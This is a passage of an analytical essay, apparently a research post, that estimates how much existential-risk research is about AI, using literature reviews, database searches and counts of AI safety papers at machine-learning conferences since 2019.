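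| Collection | AI documents | All documents | AI's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 276 | 1,105 | 25% |
| With 1,000 papers on nuclear war | 276 | 2,105 | 13% |
| With 1,000 forum posts on AI | 1,276 | 2,105 | 61% |
| With both | 1,276 | 3,105 | 41% |

Adding about 300 of the extra nuclear papers would be enough to make nuclear war the most-studied hazard instead of AI. AI would gain a majority of the literature if 554 forum posts were added.

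Adding missing documents raises AI's share only if more than a quarter of them are about AI. For example, adding 1,000 nuclear papers and 333 AI posts would leave the share at 25%, and adding the same nuclear papers with fewer AI posts would lower it.

### Why nuclear war is missing

Nuclear war has no cluster in the collection, although researchers have studied it for about as long as climate change. A few nuclear papers share references with the rest of the collection. Scouras (2019) argues that nuclear war is clearly a global catastrophic risk because of the direct destruction, the effects on the climate, and the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion, which can destroy infrastructure. Pearce and Denkenberger (2018) estimate that 100 weapons are enough for a state to deter an attack.

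Jehn and colleagues attribute the lack of nuclear research to the older community and vocabulary of nuclear war scholars. Ord (2020) gives a similar history in *The precipice*. Nuclear war was the one dominant risk during the Cold War, so philosophers discussed the new moral questions under the name "nuclear ethics". The discussion faded when the Cold War ended.

Research on nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow a nuclear war, is a good test of this explanation. Coupe and colleagues (2019) simulated the climate after such a war, and Xia and colleagues (2022) used the results to simulate the effects on the world's food supply. Both studies are about a global catastrophe, but Jehn and colleagues list them among the work their search missed. This fits the explanation, because nuclear winter researchers have closer ties to climate science than to the institutes that study existential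 risk. But Xia and colleagues published 20 years after Bostrom's paper, when the newer terms were available to them, so the community that researchers belong to matters more than the age of their subject, which has only an indirect effect.

The explanation fits climate change less well, because that topic also had a large research community before 2002 but still has the second-largest cluster. Jehn and colleagues say this cluster mainly represents work by catastrophic-risk researchers on the climate, and less so work by climate scientists on catastrophic risk. Catastrophic-risk researchers could also have written about nuclear war, but they mostly didn't. The vocabulary of the older nuclear-war community can explain why its own papers are missing, but not why the newer field produced so few.

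Jehn and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for some of the gaps, which is that researchers writing technical papers often see no need to mention the larger catastrophe that motivated the work. Jehn led a 2024 study of how seaweed could help feed people after a nuclear war, and the paper uses neither search term, though he clearly knew both. The search could miss AI papers for the same reason. Someone who works on AI because they fear extinction may write a paper about a training method without mentioning extinction.

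Some newer authors do use the terms of existential-risk research for nuclear war. *The Existential Risks of Nuclear Weapons* (Roeser, 2026) discusses the ethics of these weapons and the role of moral emotions. Roeser, a philosopher of technology, writes that discussion of nuclear weapons in that discipline is "virtually nonexistent". This is only one paper, but it suggests that people who come to the subject from outside nuclear studies may be more willing to use the newer vocabulary.

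### Other missing research on hazards

Asteroids and ecosystem collapse are nearly absent too. Some ecosystem research uses the idea of planetary boundaries, which are limits on how far people can disturb Earth's natural systems without making them unstable. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* treats planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risks as two ways of assessing existential risk. According to its abstract, there tends to be little engagement between the two literatures, so a search for the terms of one will miss much of the other.

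Even climate change is underrepresented. Jehn and colleagues name two missing works, the Stern Review and Weitzman's 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change, discusses human extinction as a possible reason to give future welfare less weight than present welfare. Other gaps include research on simultaneous harvest failures in several major farming regions and historical work on how societies collapse. Jehn and colleagues found no documents that explicitly examined great-power conflict as a global catastrophic risk.

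Very little of this work is about AI, so adding it would lower AI's share. How far the share would fall depends on how much is added. TERRA, the crowdsourced bibliography, covers war, cosmic disasters and ecosystem failure, but CSER limits it to publications of general interest, partly because the literature on specific risks is "too voluminous to catalogue".

A broader search also brings in more irrelevant papers. CSER's *All publications* lists Ifft's *Preventing Nuclear War* (2024), which belongs in any broad collection, but also a paper on COVID-19 and diabetes.

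A fair comparison would broaden the search equally for every hazard. If it includes every study of nuclear winter, it should probably also include technical research on AI safety. If it includes all climate science, then perhaps it should also include all AI research, most of which has nothing to do with catastrophe. AI's share would then mostly reflect the relative sizes of two very large fields, rather than what people who study existential risk choose to work on.

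### Existential risks in UN documents

The United Nations pays far more attention to nuclear war than the academic field does. In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) found that nuclear war accounted for 67 of the 97 mentions of existential risks in the UN Digital Library, or 69%.

The blog of Adapt Research, where Boyd works, describes the method as a systematic search of the library's documents. The paper highlights many alternatives to "existential risk", such as "human extinction", "existential threat" and "annihilation of humanity". Searching for these phrases too makes it easier to find writing on nuclear war by people who don't use the field's terms.

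If each mention counts once, only 30 are left for all the other hazards, including AI, and for existential risk in general, so AI could have at most 31% of the mentions. Its actual share was probably much lower, because Boyd and Wilson describe mentions of the other risks as "scant".

This count measures mentions in UN documents, not AI's share of research. A mention can be a single sentence in a speech or resolution, and the UN has worked on nuclear disarmament for decades. The count dates from 2020, before ChatGPT made AI a common subject of diplomacy.

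The two teams also draw opposite conclusions about which risks are neglected. Boyd and Wilson want the UN to address AI and other neglected threats in the way it already tries to deal with nuclear war and asteroids. Jehn and colleagues want catastrophic-risk researchers to pay more attention to nuclear war. Both could be right, since the first team is describing neglect by diplomats and the second is describing neglect by academics.

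### AI research outside journals

Many AI safety researchers share their work online without publishing it in a journal. One of the main places is the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. A LessWrong post, *Unintentional AI safety research*, cites a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues in which about half the respondents called the forum their primary platform for sharing research. OpenAlex does not include posts like those on the forum.

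Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, tried to collect the existing research on AI alignment, including work published informally. They found 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 1,326 blog posts, 707 papers on the preprint server arXiv and 372 other manuscripts. Jehn and colleagues cite this project as evidence that only a small fraction of the research appeared in traditional academic outlets.

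The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the small number of papers partly reflects how the team collected them. The team also used a classifier, a program that learns to recognise relevant documents, to add another 4,621 arXiv papers. With those included, arXiv papers outnumber Alignment Forum posts by more than two to one. The team's forum summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, reports that the arXiv data also showed a spurious fall in the number of papers in recent years, which the team corrected in the published dataset.

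Kirchner and colleagues published these figures in June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so they don't describe how AI safety researchers publish today. But the informal literature was large enough in 2022 that adding all 2,138 Alignment Forum posts to the hypothetical collection would raise AI's share from 25% to 74%.

That 74% is too high to be a serious estimate. A forum post can be much shorter than a paper, and some posts summarise papers that the collection may already include. Alignment research also doesn't have to be about existential risk. And if AI's informal literature counts, then blog posts, newspaper articles and think-tank reports on other hazards should count too. Sundaram and Mani (2025) say in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* that much of the field's work appears in such reports, on the EA Forum, or even in shared Google documents. These examples don't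 show whether more than a quarter of all this material is about AI, but the size of the Alignment Forum makes that likely.

OpenAlex does include many preprints, and Jehn and colleagues recommend that forum authors post their work on preprint servers so that others can find it. If a preprint is missing, the more likely reason is that it doesn't use the search terms or that it shares too few references with the other documents. The search found Bailey's 2023 arXiv preprint, for example, which suggests that out-of-control technology such as AI may explain why we see no alien civilisations, but it was set aside for the second reason.

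### The choice of database and search term

Searching for the same two terms in different databases gives very different totals. Sundaram and Mani searched Scopus and Web of Science for English-language publications up to 2024:

| Database | "Existential risk" | "Global catastrophic risk" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scopus | 455 | 131 |
| Web of Science | 244 | 76 |

Scopus has at most 586 documents that use either term, compared with the 3,437 that Jehn and colleagues found in OpenAlex. Their use of full texts probably explains much of the difference. These totals are not broken down by hazard, so they don't show whether AI's share is higher or lower in the smaller databases.

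The choice of search term has a more predictable effect. "Existential risk" returns more than three times as many documents as "global catastrophic risk" in both databases. Jehn and colleagues recommend "global catastrophic risk" because people use it more consistently, but most papers in their AI cluster use "existential risk". Searching only for "global catastrophic risk" would therefore remove many of the AI papers. It would also remove most of the pandemic papers, so AI's share would probably fall by a smaller percentage than the number of AI papers.

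### Errors within the search results

About half the documents in the OpenAlex search had no connection to the main group. That sounds like a serious problem for the estimate, but the documents that Jehn and colleagues recovered by hand suggest otherwise. Their review describes 24 relevant ones:

- 13 on the foundations of the field
- 6 on AI
- 4 on pandemics
- 1 on food security

AI makes up exactly a quarter of these 24 unconnected documents, so putting them back would leave its share at 25%. The AI papers include Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence that AI systems might seek power, and Nindler's 2019 paper on how the UN could help manage AI. The team chose these 24 because they seemed important, so the rest of the unconnected documents could have a different mix. The effect of leaving out the unconnected documents is therefore unknown, but there is no sign that it is large.

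Missing or faulty reference lists in OpenAlex would bias AI's share if AI papers had better or worse records than other works. Many of the recovered documents on the field's foundations are books, so the method may undercount general works more than AI papers, which would make AI's share slightly too high.

Documents that use "existential risk" loosely can also push the estimate in either direction. Removing 100 irrelevant documents from the clusters on pandemics, transhumanism and other subjects would raise AI's share from 25% to about 27%. Removing 100 from the AI cluster, such as papers on the legal status of robots, would lower it to about 18%. One irrelevant document in the AI cluster would therefore cancel out about three elsewhere. Jehn and colleagues don't count the irrelevant documents in each cluster, so the overall effect is unknown.

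The search also missed relevant papers that use the search terms only in the main text when OpenAlex had no full text for them. Jehn and colleagues think this may be why they missed work by Torres and by Kallenborn and Ackerman on who could cause a global catastrophe. AI researchers often post free copies of their papers, which makes the full text easier to search. These omissions may therefore raise AI's share, but the size of the effect is unknown.

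The two search terms are in English, so the search would also miss most research written entirely in other languages. The effect of this omission on AI's share is unknown too. Sundaram and Mani mention Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a think tank that focuses on Latin American perspectives, and list a graduate school in Kyoto devoted to human survivability. Including work by researchers outside the English-speaking world would lower AI's share if they are more concerned with hazards such as earthquakes, floods or food shortages, but the share could stay the same or rise if many of them also write about AI.

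## Did AI's share rise after 2014?

The number of AI papers rose sharply, but that doesn't show that AI's share of the research grew. According to Jehn and colleagues, the catastrophic-risk literature as a whole grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, or by about 23% a year. If AI papers had made up a quarter of that literature every year, their number would still have risen from two or three a year to about 38.

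This growth looks real, although some of the documents contributing to it mention existential risk only in passing. Jehn and colleagues report a similar trend in data from TERRA, the crowdsourced bibliography, which includes only papers that someone has judged relevant.

### Two statements about the trend

Jehn and colleagues describe AI's share in two ways that don't obviously fit together. In their section on the field's development, they write that the foundations and governance clusters were more dominant from 2000 to 2010, and that the proportions "have stayed fairly similar" since then. They don't name AI among the main changes, which are a steady decline in governance, a new food security cluster from 2015, and a jump in pandemic papers in 2020. Later in the article, they write that much of the field's early work gave major attention to AI and that "this has intensified over time".

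Their supplement charts each cluster's percentage of the documents in every year, but the text gives AI's share only as "usually around a quarter". That phrase fits a fairly flat share better than a steep rise. It would be an odd description if AI had climbed from 10% in 2012 to 35% in 2023. A smaller rise, such as from 20% to 28%, would fit both statements.

The sentence about similar proportions was already in the version that Jehn and colleagues first submitted. In spring 2025, they added the remark about intensifying attention in reply to a referee who thought the focus on AI had come later than the draft claimed, but they gave no new figures to support it. The sentence about proportions deserves more weight on the question of AI's share because it describes a chart, whereas the remark summarizes the field's history.

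Both could still be true. Attention to AI has certainly intensified in the sense that more papers on it appear each year. It has probably also grown since the 2000s, when general work on foundations and governance made up more of the literature. Authors in other clusters may also discuss AI at greater length now, which wouldn't show up in the AI cluster's share.

AI's share can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2020 the total number of documents fell, although scientific publishing as a whole did not, and only the pandemics cluster grew. Jehn and colleagues suspect that researchers put other work aside for COVID-19. Suppose 30 of 120 documents were about AI one year, and the total then fell to 100 for this reason. AI's share would rise from 25% to 30% if the number of AI papers stayed at 30, but fall to 20% if that number dropped to 20. Neither change would be strong evidence of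 how seriously researchers took AI.

### Why the early years are weak evidence

With only 10 documents in a year, a single paper changes AI's share by 10 percentage points. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, gives a sense of how much chance could matter. It estimates a range for an underlying proportion from a count, and it works better for small numbers than the simplest textbook formula, which for 2 papers out of 10 gives a range that starts at −5%. The Wilson formula is:

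(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of documents, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 2 AI papers out of 10, p is 0.2 and the formula gives 0.283 ± 0.227, or roughly 6% to 51%. The paper counts in this table are illustrative, but the totals are close to those for 2010 and 2023:

| AI papers | All documents | AI's share | 95% interval |
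|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 2% to 40% |
| 2 | 10 | 20% | 6% to 51% |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 38 | 150 | 25% | 19% to 33% |

Each of the three early intervals contains the entire last interval. Finding 1 AI paper among 10 in 2010 and 38 AI papers in 2023 would suggest that AI's share had more than doubled. If 3 of the 10 papers had been about AI, the share would appear to have fallen. Neither result would be good evidence that researchers' interests had changed.

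The collection is meant to be a full count rather than a random sample, so if 2 of 10 papers in a year are about AI, the share that year is exactly 20%. The interval matters when we use the papers to infer how inclined researchers were to write about AI, since one more grant or one slow journal could easily have changed the result. If anything, the interval is too narrow for this purpose, because it is calculated as if papers were independent, when one productive author or one edited book can account for much of a small field's output in a year.

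AI's share could also seem to rise just because AI papers became easier for the clustering software to tell apart from the rest. Jehn and colleagues place Bostrom's 2002 paper in the foundations cluster, although AI is one of the hazards it ranks. Other early papers that gave AI a lot of attention may be there too, because they cited general works and had few papers on AI risk to cite. Later authors had many more, so the software could more easily group their papers into an AI cluster.

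### When did the focus on AI begin?

The draft that Jehn and colleagues submitted attributed AI's prominence to the field's origins, saying that the field "started out with a focus on risks from advanced AI". In the published review, dated 15 March 2025, the second referee called this claim "potentially misleading" and argued that the field's history goes back further and has more to do with nuclear weapons. The referee pointed out that Bostrom's 2002 paper has only one paragraph on AI and the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* only one chapter. In the referee's view, researchers turned to AI only later, "after studying the topic more", and are very unlikely to shift their attention elsewhere.

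The referee is nearly right about the paper. Bostrom gives one paragraph to a badly programmed superintelligence, which he ranks fourth among eleven ways for humanity to go extinct suddenly. In his example, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing that person in the process. A few shorter passages also discuss superintelligence, including one about a small group that controls the first such machine and imposes its values on the world. But Bostrom gives far more space to nanotechnology, including a long discussion of when a country might be justified in attacking another to stop dangerous nanobots from spreading.

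Bostrom also recommends developing superintelligence early. He reasons that people will have to face its dangers eventually, and that a superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up work on defences against nanotechnology. This differs greatly from the later view that AI is the most worrying hazard.

The referee is right about the book as well. The Future of Humanity Institute's 2008 collection has 21 chapters after the introduction, and only one has AI as its stated subject, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk". Nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, supervolcanoes, comets and asteroids, and exploding stars each have a chapter. The institute's page for the book lists nine kinds of danger, and "general artificial intelligence" is eighth.

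Jehn and colleagues replied six days later and rewrote the passage. In the printed version, they trace thinking about global catastrophes back to nuclear war and say the 2002 paper mentioned AI only in passing, which slightly understates AI's place in Bostrom's ranking. They then attribute the focus on AI to "much of the early work" that used the new terms. They also changed the section's heading from "More balanced topic selection" to "More research on a wider range of topics".

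This was only a partial concession. In another section, the draft had said that early scholars like Bostrom and Seth Baum considered AI a serious threat. Jehn and colleagues dropped the names but wrote that many early scholars "were particularly interested in risks from advanced AI". An EA Forum summary of their review, posted after publication, again says that AI's dominance reflects "the field's origins" and more recent concern about rapid technological progress.

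Their evidence for this early interest is that the foundations and AI clusters share many references. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Jehn and colleagues found a similarly prominent overlap between foundations and climate change, which an early interest in AI can't explain. Their measure adds up the links between all the papers in two clusters, so big clusters tend to have big overlaps, and AI and climate change are the two biggest hazard clusters. The overlap also covers papers from every year, so a 2022 AI paper that cites Bostrom adds to it just as a 2009 paper would.

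The referee has the stronger case about the two founding works, but those works don't explain why the focus on AI came later. The referee says it came "after studying the topic more" but offers no evidence that this was the reason. Founders and donors could have turned to AI in those years because arguments persuaded them, because it interested them personally, or because they mostly talked to one another.

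If AI's share has been fairly stable since about 2010, then AI became a major topic within a few years of a book that gave it one chapter in 21. In that case, neither *Superintelligence*, which appeared later, nor Open Philanthropy, which began funding AI safety in 2015, could have created AI's large share, although both may have helped to maintain it as the field grew. But there were few papers around 2010, so it is hard to be sure that AI's share was already large.

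### AI safety papers in the 2010s

Counts of AI safety research seem to show a clearer change in the mid-2010s. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers published from 1985 to 2019 and found a "significant increase in research activity since 2015". We would expect this timing if *Superintelligence* and the events of early 2015 had prompted much more research.

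These results depend heavily on a broad definition of AI safety. The search covered eleven areas, including privacy, fairness, AI ethics and explainability (making a system's decisions understandable to people). Juric and colleagues adjusted their search terms until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant to AI safety in this broad sense. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249. More than 1,000 papers had "decision trees" as a keyword and 929 had "fuzzy systems". Both are established techniques with no special connection to human extinction.

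Explainability contributed most to the growth. Juric and colleagues attribute the rapid growth of some areas mainly to practical uses of AI in fields such as medicine and transport. Two longer-term topics received much less attention: how to make sure people can interrupt an AI system, and how to stop a system from earning rewards in ways its designers didn't intend. Value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match human values, grew suddenly from "relative obscurity" but was still one of the smaller topics.

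Papers on AI ethics increased steadily from 2003 and sharply from 2010, while there was little work on AI policy until 2018. The increase since 2015 therefore combines several trends that started at different times. Juric and colleagues also warn that the growing number of places to publish could bias the trend. Their count probably misses some of the research closest to existential risk, because much of it appeared on blogs and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided to keep most of its work private.

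Yearly publications in the collection behind *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) also start to increase at about the same time, in 2016. The paper suggests that the spread of deep learning was part of the cause, which is a plausible explanation for the growth in both counts. Deep learning systems were becoming useful but were hard to understand and easy to fool, so engineers had reasons to study their failures even if they had not read Bostrom.

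Neither of these trends shows whether AI safety's share of AI research rose, because AI safety papers could triple while their share stayed the same if all AI research tripled too. A newer paper, *Whose Safety?* (2026), does measure the share. It classified 34 papers, or 0.5% of those accepted in 2020 at the venues it covers, as AI safety, and the sharpest rise it found came only between 2023 and 2024. The same venues accepted 318 papers on AI ethics in 2020, more than nine times as many. A definition that combines the two subjects, like the one in Juric and colleagues, will therefore mostly count ethics papers at venues like these.

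By this narrower definition, AI safety was still a very small part of AI research at these venues six years after *Superintelligence* was published. The book may have changed what people who already studied existential risk read and cited.

### Is there a break in 2014?

The reported data on the catastrophic-risk literature show no break in AI's share in 2014 or the years just after. Papers take time to write and publish, so a book from 2014 would probably affect the literature mainly from 2015 onward. The only change Jehn and colleagues date to 2015 is the start of the food-security cluster, which would have slightly lowered AI's share if nothing else had changed.

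AI's share could have risen moderately without the data clearly showing it. Suppose the collection had 100 documents from before 2015, of which 20 were about AI, and 1,000 later ones, of which 250 were. AI's share would have risen from 20% to 25%, but the 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 13. Grouping the years helps, but there are too few early papers to detect a small change. A doubling would be much easier to detect. With the same totals, a rise from 12% to 25% would have an interval of about 6 to 20 points.

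The fairly stable share counts somewhat against the idea that AI's lead in this literature grew with the evidence. Deep learning advanced rapidly during the 2010s, and if researchers had responded by turning from other hazards to AI, AI's share should have kept rising. Under the founder explanation, AI's share would have been high early and stayed high. That fits the years after 2010 better, but it fits the 2000s less well because the founding works gave AI only a small place. But AI papers could have multiplied in response to progress in AI without gaining a larger share, because researchers on other hazards were also gathering evidence and attracting new colleagues.

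## What changed after 2023?

The latest published count of the catastrophic-risk literature by hazard appears to be by Jehn and colleagues, who downloaded their data on 3 July 2024, 19 months after the release of ChatGPT. Their last full year is 2023, and authors wrote many of that year's papers before ChatGPT came out. The data for the first half of 2024 don't help much. If they included 75 documents and about a quarter were about AI, the 95% interval for AI's share would run from 17% to 36%, so a rise of several percentage points would be hard to tell from chance.

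TERRA, the crowdsourced bibliography, could supply a newer count, because its neural network still screens new publications every month. CSER publishes the results in monthly updates but doesn't total them by hazard. *TERRA updates 2019-2021* lists 34 publications for the four months from October 2020 to January 2021, or about 100 a year at that rate. One person could sort that many by hazard in a few days. Repeating the OpenAlex search would take more work, but the results would be easier to compare with the old ones.

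The newer counts cover only AI safety papers. They measure how much AI research is about safety rather than how much existential-risk research is about AI, but they are still the best available evidence of what researchers did after ChatGPT's release.

### Safety papers at three conferences

The most recent count is *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on LessWrong. It covers every paper accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading conferences in machine learning, where researchers publish much of their best work at conferences instead of in journals. The team gave the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers to a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which put each paper in one of four classes:

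- AI safety, with a focus on misalignment and the most advanced systems
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The team then sorted the safety papers into 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to each paper on a seven-point scale. This is a much narrower definition than the one Juric and colleagues used for the 2010s, which included fairness and explainability. In total, 2,328 papers (4.2%) were about safety:

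| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold from 2019 to 2026, partly because the conferences grew. They accepted more than four times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019, even without NeurIPS. The share of papers about safety rose 25-fold, but that figure depends on a starting count of nine papers. Five more safety papers in 2019 would have reduced it to 16-fold. The increase since 2023, about 5.5-fold in three years, is more reliable.

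Safety's share made its biggest proportional jump between 2023 and 2024, about when an effect of ChatGPT should appear. Submission deadlines for the 2023 conferences ran from September 2022 to May 2023, so 2024 was the first year in which all three conferences had deadlines well after ChatGPT's release. The share rose by 2.6 percentage points in 2024, 1.9 in 2025 and 2.3 in 2026.

*Whose Safety?* provides a partial check on the LessWrong post, using a similar definition. It found 160 safety papers (1.5%) in 2023, 580 (4.0%) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, by which time safety had overtaken AI ethics. These shares are very close to the post's. But ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supplied 59% of the papers in this count too, and its classification also relied on language models, so the agreement mostly shows that two teams can agree closely on what counts as safety research.

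Both counts leave out preprints, blog posts and reports, where a lot of safety research appears. The LessWrong post therefore describes its results as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not a survey of the whole safety field. If researchers who used to post on the Alignment Forum had started submitting to conferences, the count would rise even if they did no more research than before. Such a shift probably explains only a small part of the rise, because most of the growth came from researchers outside the specialist safety organisations.

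### What the safety papers study

The subfields show that most of these papers are about how to understand, train or attack AI models:

| Subfield | Papers | What the research involves |
|---|---:|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Working out what happens inside a model |
| Alignment training | 457 | Training models to behave as people want |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Resisting inputs designed to fool a model |
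| Red-teaming | 286 | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses |
| Safeguards | 199 | Preventing harmful uses and answers |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Supervising work that people struggle to check |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Testing for abilities that could do great harm |
| Monitoring | 53 | Watching models for signs of bad behaviour |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | Problems that arise when AI systems interact |
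| Scheming and deception | 34 | Models that mislead people or hide their aims |
| Agent foundations | 27 | Mathematical theory of goal-directed systems |
| Policy and governance | 26 | Rules and institutions for AI |
| Control | 9 | Limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | Predicting AI progress and planning for it |
| Model organisms | 5 | Deliberately building flawed models to study them |
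| Biorisk | 3 | Biological dangers involving AI |
| AI welfare | 2 | Whether AI systems have interests of their own |

The four largest subfields account for 73% of the papers. Adversarial robustness was the largest from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. At first, almost no papers covered dangerous capabilities, deception or monitoring.

The subfields with the clearest connection to catastrophe are much smaller. Dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming and deception, agent foundations, control, model organisms and biorisk have 133 papers between them, or just under 6% of the safety total. Little of the growth is therefore in subfields that are obviously about catastrophe. But the 6% doesn't measure how many papers are motivated by fear of extinction, since an interpretability researcher, for example, may want to catch a deceptive model before it can do any damage.

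### A much wider definition

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a broader definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes safety research as work on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with few harmful side effects in real use. This includes work on explainability, undesired bias, noisy data, and testing. A paper on how to stop a credit-scoring system from discriminating by race would count.

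The definition is also narrow in that policy research and papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify. A paper on how widespread use of AI might eventually destabilise governments doesn't qualify, because the effect is too indirect. Many of the philosophical and political papers in Jehn and colleagues' AI cluster would probably not qualify either. The Observatory therefore counts far more papers than they do but misses some of those most concerned with extinction.

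Staff at the Georgetown center labelled articles by hand, and the team then wrote rules, many based on keywords, to predict those labels. The team kept the rules that were right about at least 74% of the articles they flagged, trained a classifier on the results, and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its database. ETO describes the resulting totals as estimates.

| Period | AI safety articles | Growth over the period | Share of AI research |
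|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | 2% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | about 2% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | – | about 3% |

The first row comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which lists data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the notable topics. The second comes from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*.

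The figures in the third row are inferred from other numbers. ETO counts 11,829 safety articles by authors at American organisations (21% of the total) and 6,772 by authors at Chinese organisations (12%). Both imply a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts research on AI in medicine at nearly 200,000 articles, roughly 10% of all AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Dividing 56,000 by 2 million gives a safety share of 2.8%. This is weak evidence that the share rose from 2%, because rounding could account for much of the apparent rise and ETO has changed its database since the earlier releases.

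ETO reports an especially big jump in 2023, but its growth figures suggest that safety research, broadly defined, grew about as fast in 2018, long before ChatGPT. The figures imply 4.12 times as many articles in 2023 as in 2018 (growth of 312%) and 4.15 times as many in 2022 as in 2017. Assuming the counts for individual years stayed the same between releases, these ratios can be so similar only if the number of articles grew about as fast from 2017 to 2018 as from 2022 to 2023.

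The narrower definition gives the larger share, 6.1% at the three conferences in 2025, probably because the two shares have different denominators. The conferences attract many of the people who build and study the most advanced models, while the Observatory's 2 million articles include a lot of applied work, such as programs that read medical scans.

### Papers that use the phrase "AI safety"

*Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) analysed 608 documents from a Scopus search for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords, covering publications up to 20 June 2025. The yearly total rose from 45 in 2022 to 86 in 2023 and 198 in 2024. Another 120 appeared in 2025 by the cut-off date, a pace of about 250 for the full year.

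The timing matches the conference counts, but the increase from 2023 to 2024 is smaller, at 2.3-fold rather than 3.7-fold. The total is far smaller than the Observatory's because papers on noisy data or biased hiring software rarely use the term "AI safety". Use of the phrase may also have grown faster than the research itself, because the public debates of 2023 gave authors more reason to put "AI safety" in the abstract of a paper they would once have described as being about robustness.

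The newest figures are also somewhat uncertain. Azmi and colleagues write at one point that they selected the 608 most cited publications. If they did exclude papers with few citations, they will have lost more of the recent ones, which have had little time to be cited, and the true rise is steeper than they report.

In the keyword map, "existential risk", "superintelligence" and "value alignment" are closely linked, so concern about extinction is a visible part of this literature. But the most frequent technical keywords include reinforcement learning and deep learning.

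### How much of the growth is about extinction?

The LessWrong team didn't score papers for relevance to existential risk. They found that language models were poor at this and that people sometimes disagreed with one another. Their seven-point scale can't substitute for such a score, because a paper can be entirely about safety and have nothing to do with human extinction.

Alignment training is the clearest case of a subject that spread beyond safety research. One of its main techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and developers use those judgments to train it. Safety researchers helped develop RLHF, but it also makes chatbots more useful, so every company that sells a chatbot has a reason to improve the technique. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post that uses arXiv searches to track attention to different topics,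 found 25 papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. It attributes this growth to RLHF having become standard practice and no longer being a safety topic.

Interpretability is harder to judge. The same post counted about 34 papers in 2020 on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network, and about 19 times as many in 2025. Its author had to drop the word "interpretability" on its own from the search because it matched so many general machine-learning papers. Some people do this research to learn whether a model is hiding its goals, while others want to find out why it makes mistakes or are just curious about how it works. A paper's title and abstract often don't show which of these motives was behind it.

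Red-teaming is commercially useful because a company that releases a chatbot to millions of people needs to know whether a user can trick it into giving instructions for a crime. The same tests could help prevent a catastrophe if the crime were a biological attack, but most weaknesses that researchers find are far less serious. The growth in red-teaming therefore shows that models are widely used and easy to abuse, but it is much weaker evidence of how many researchers fear extinction.

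Earlier research had the same mixture. *AI Safety for Everyone* sorted 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, into eight kinds of risk, using a search completed in November 2023. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as mislabelled data that makes a classifier unreliable. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an AI system would let people correct it. The review probably understates interest in extreme risks, because the search terms "safe", "robust" and "align" would have brought in plenty of reliability research, and it left out most preprints and all forum posts. Even so, most peer-reviewed research under the heading of AI safety was about problems that engineers already had.

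According to *Whose Safety?*, only 11% of safety papers at the ten venues it covers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The low figure is a little surprising because the paper's definition of safety explicitly includes loss of control and catastrophic risk. But technical abstracts tend to describe a method and its results and leave out the motivation, so they can't show whether concern about these harms motivated the other 89% of papers.

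Papers openly and mainly about existential risk from AI remain scarce by comparison. Bareis and colleagues searched Scopus and Web of Science for such papers from any year up to September 2024 and found 81. The three conferences accepted more than four times as many safety papers in 2024 alone.

### From one share to the other

Safety's share of AI research can rise quickly while AI's share of existential-risk research stays flat. The first share compares safety papers with papers on making AI faster, cheaper or more capable. The second compares papers on AI catastrophe with papers on climate change, pandemics and other hazards, which the conference counts don't include.

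To get from one to the other, suppose we add the relevant conference papers to the catastrophic-risk literature:

AI's share = (fS + E) / (fS + E + O)

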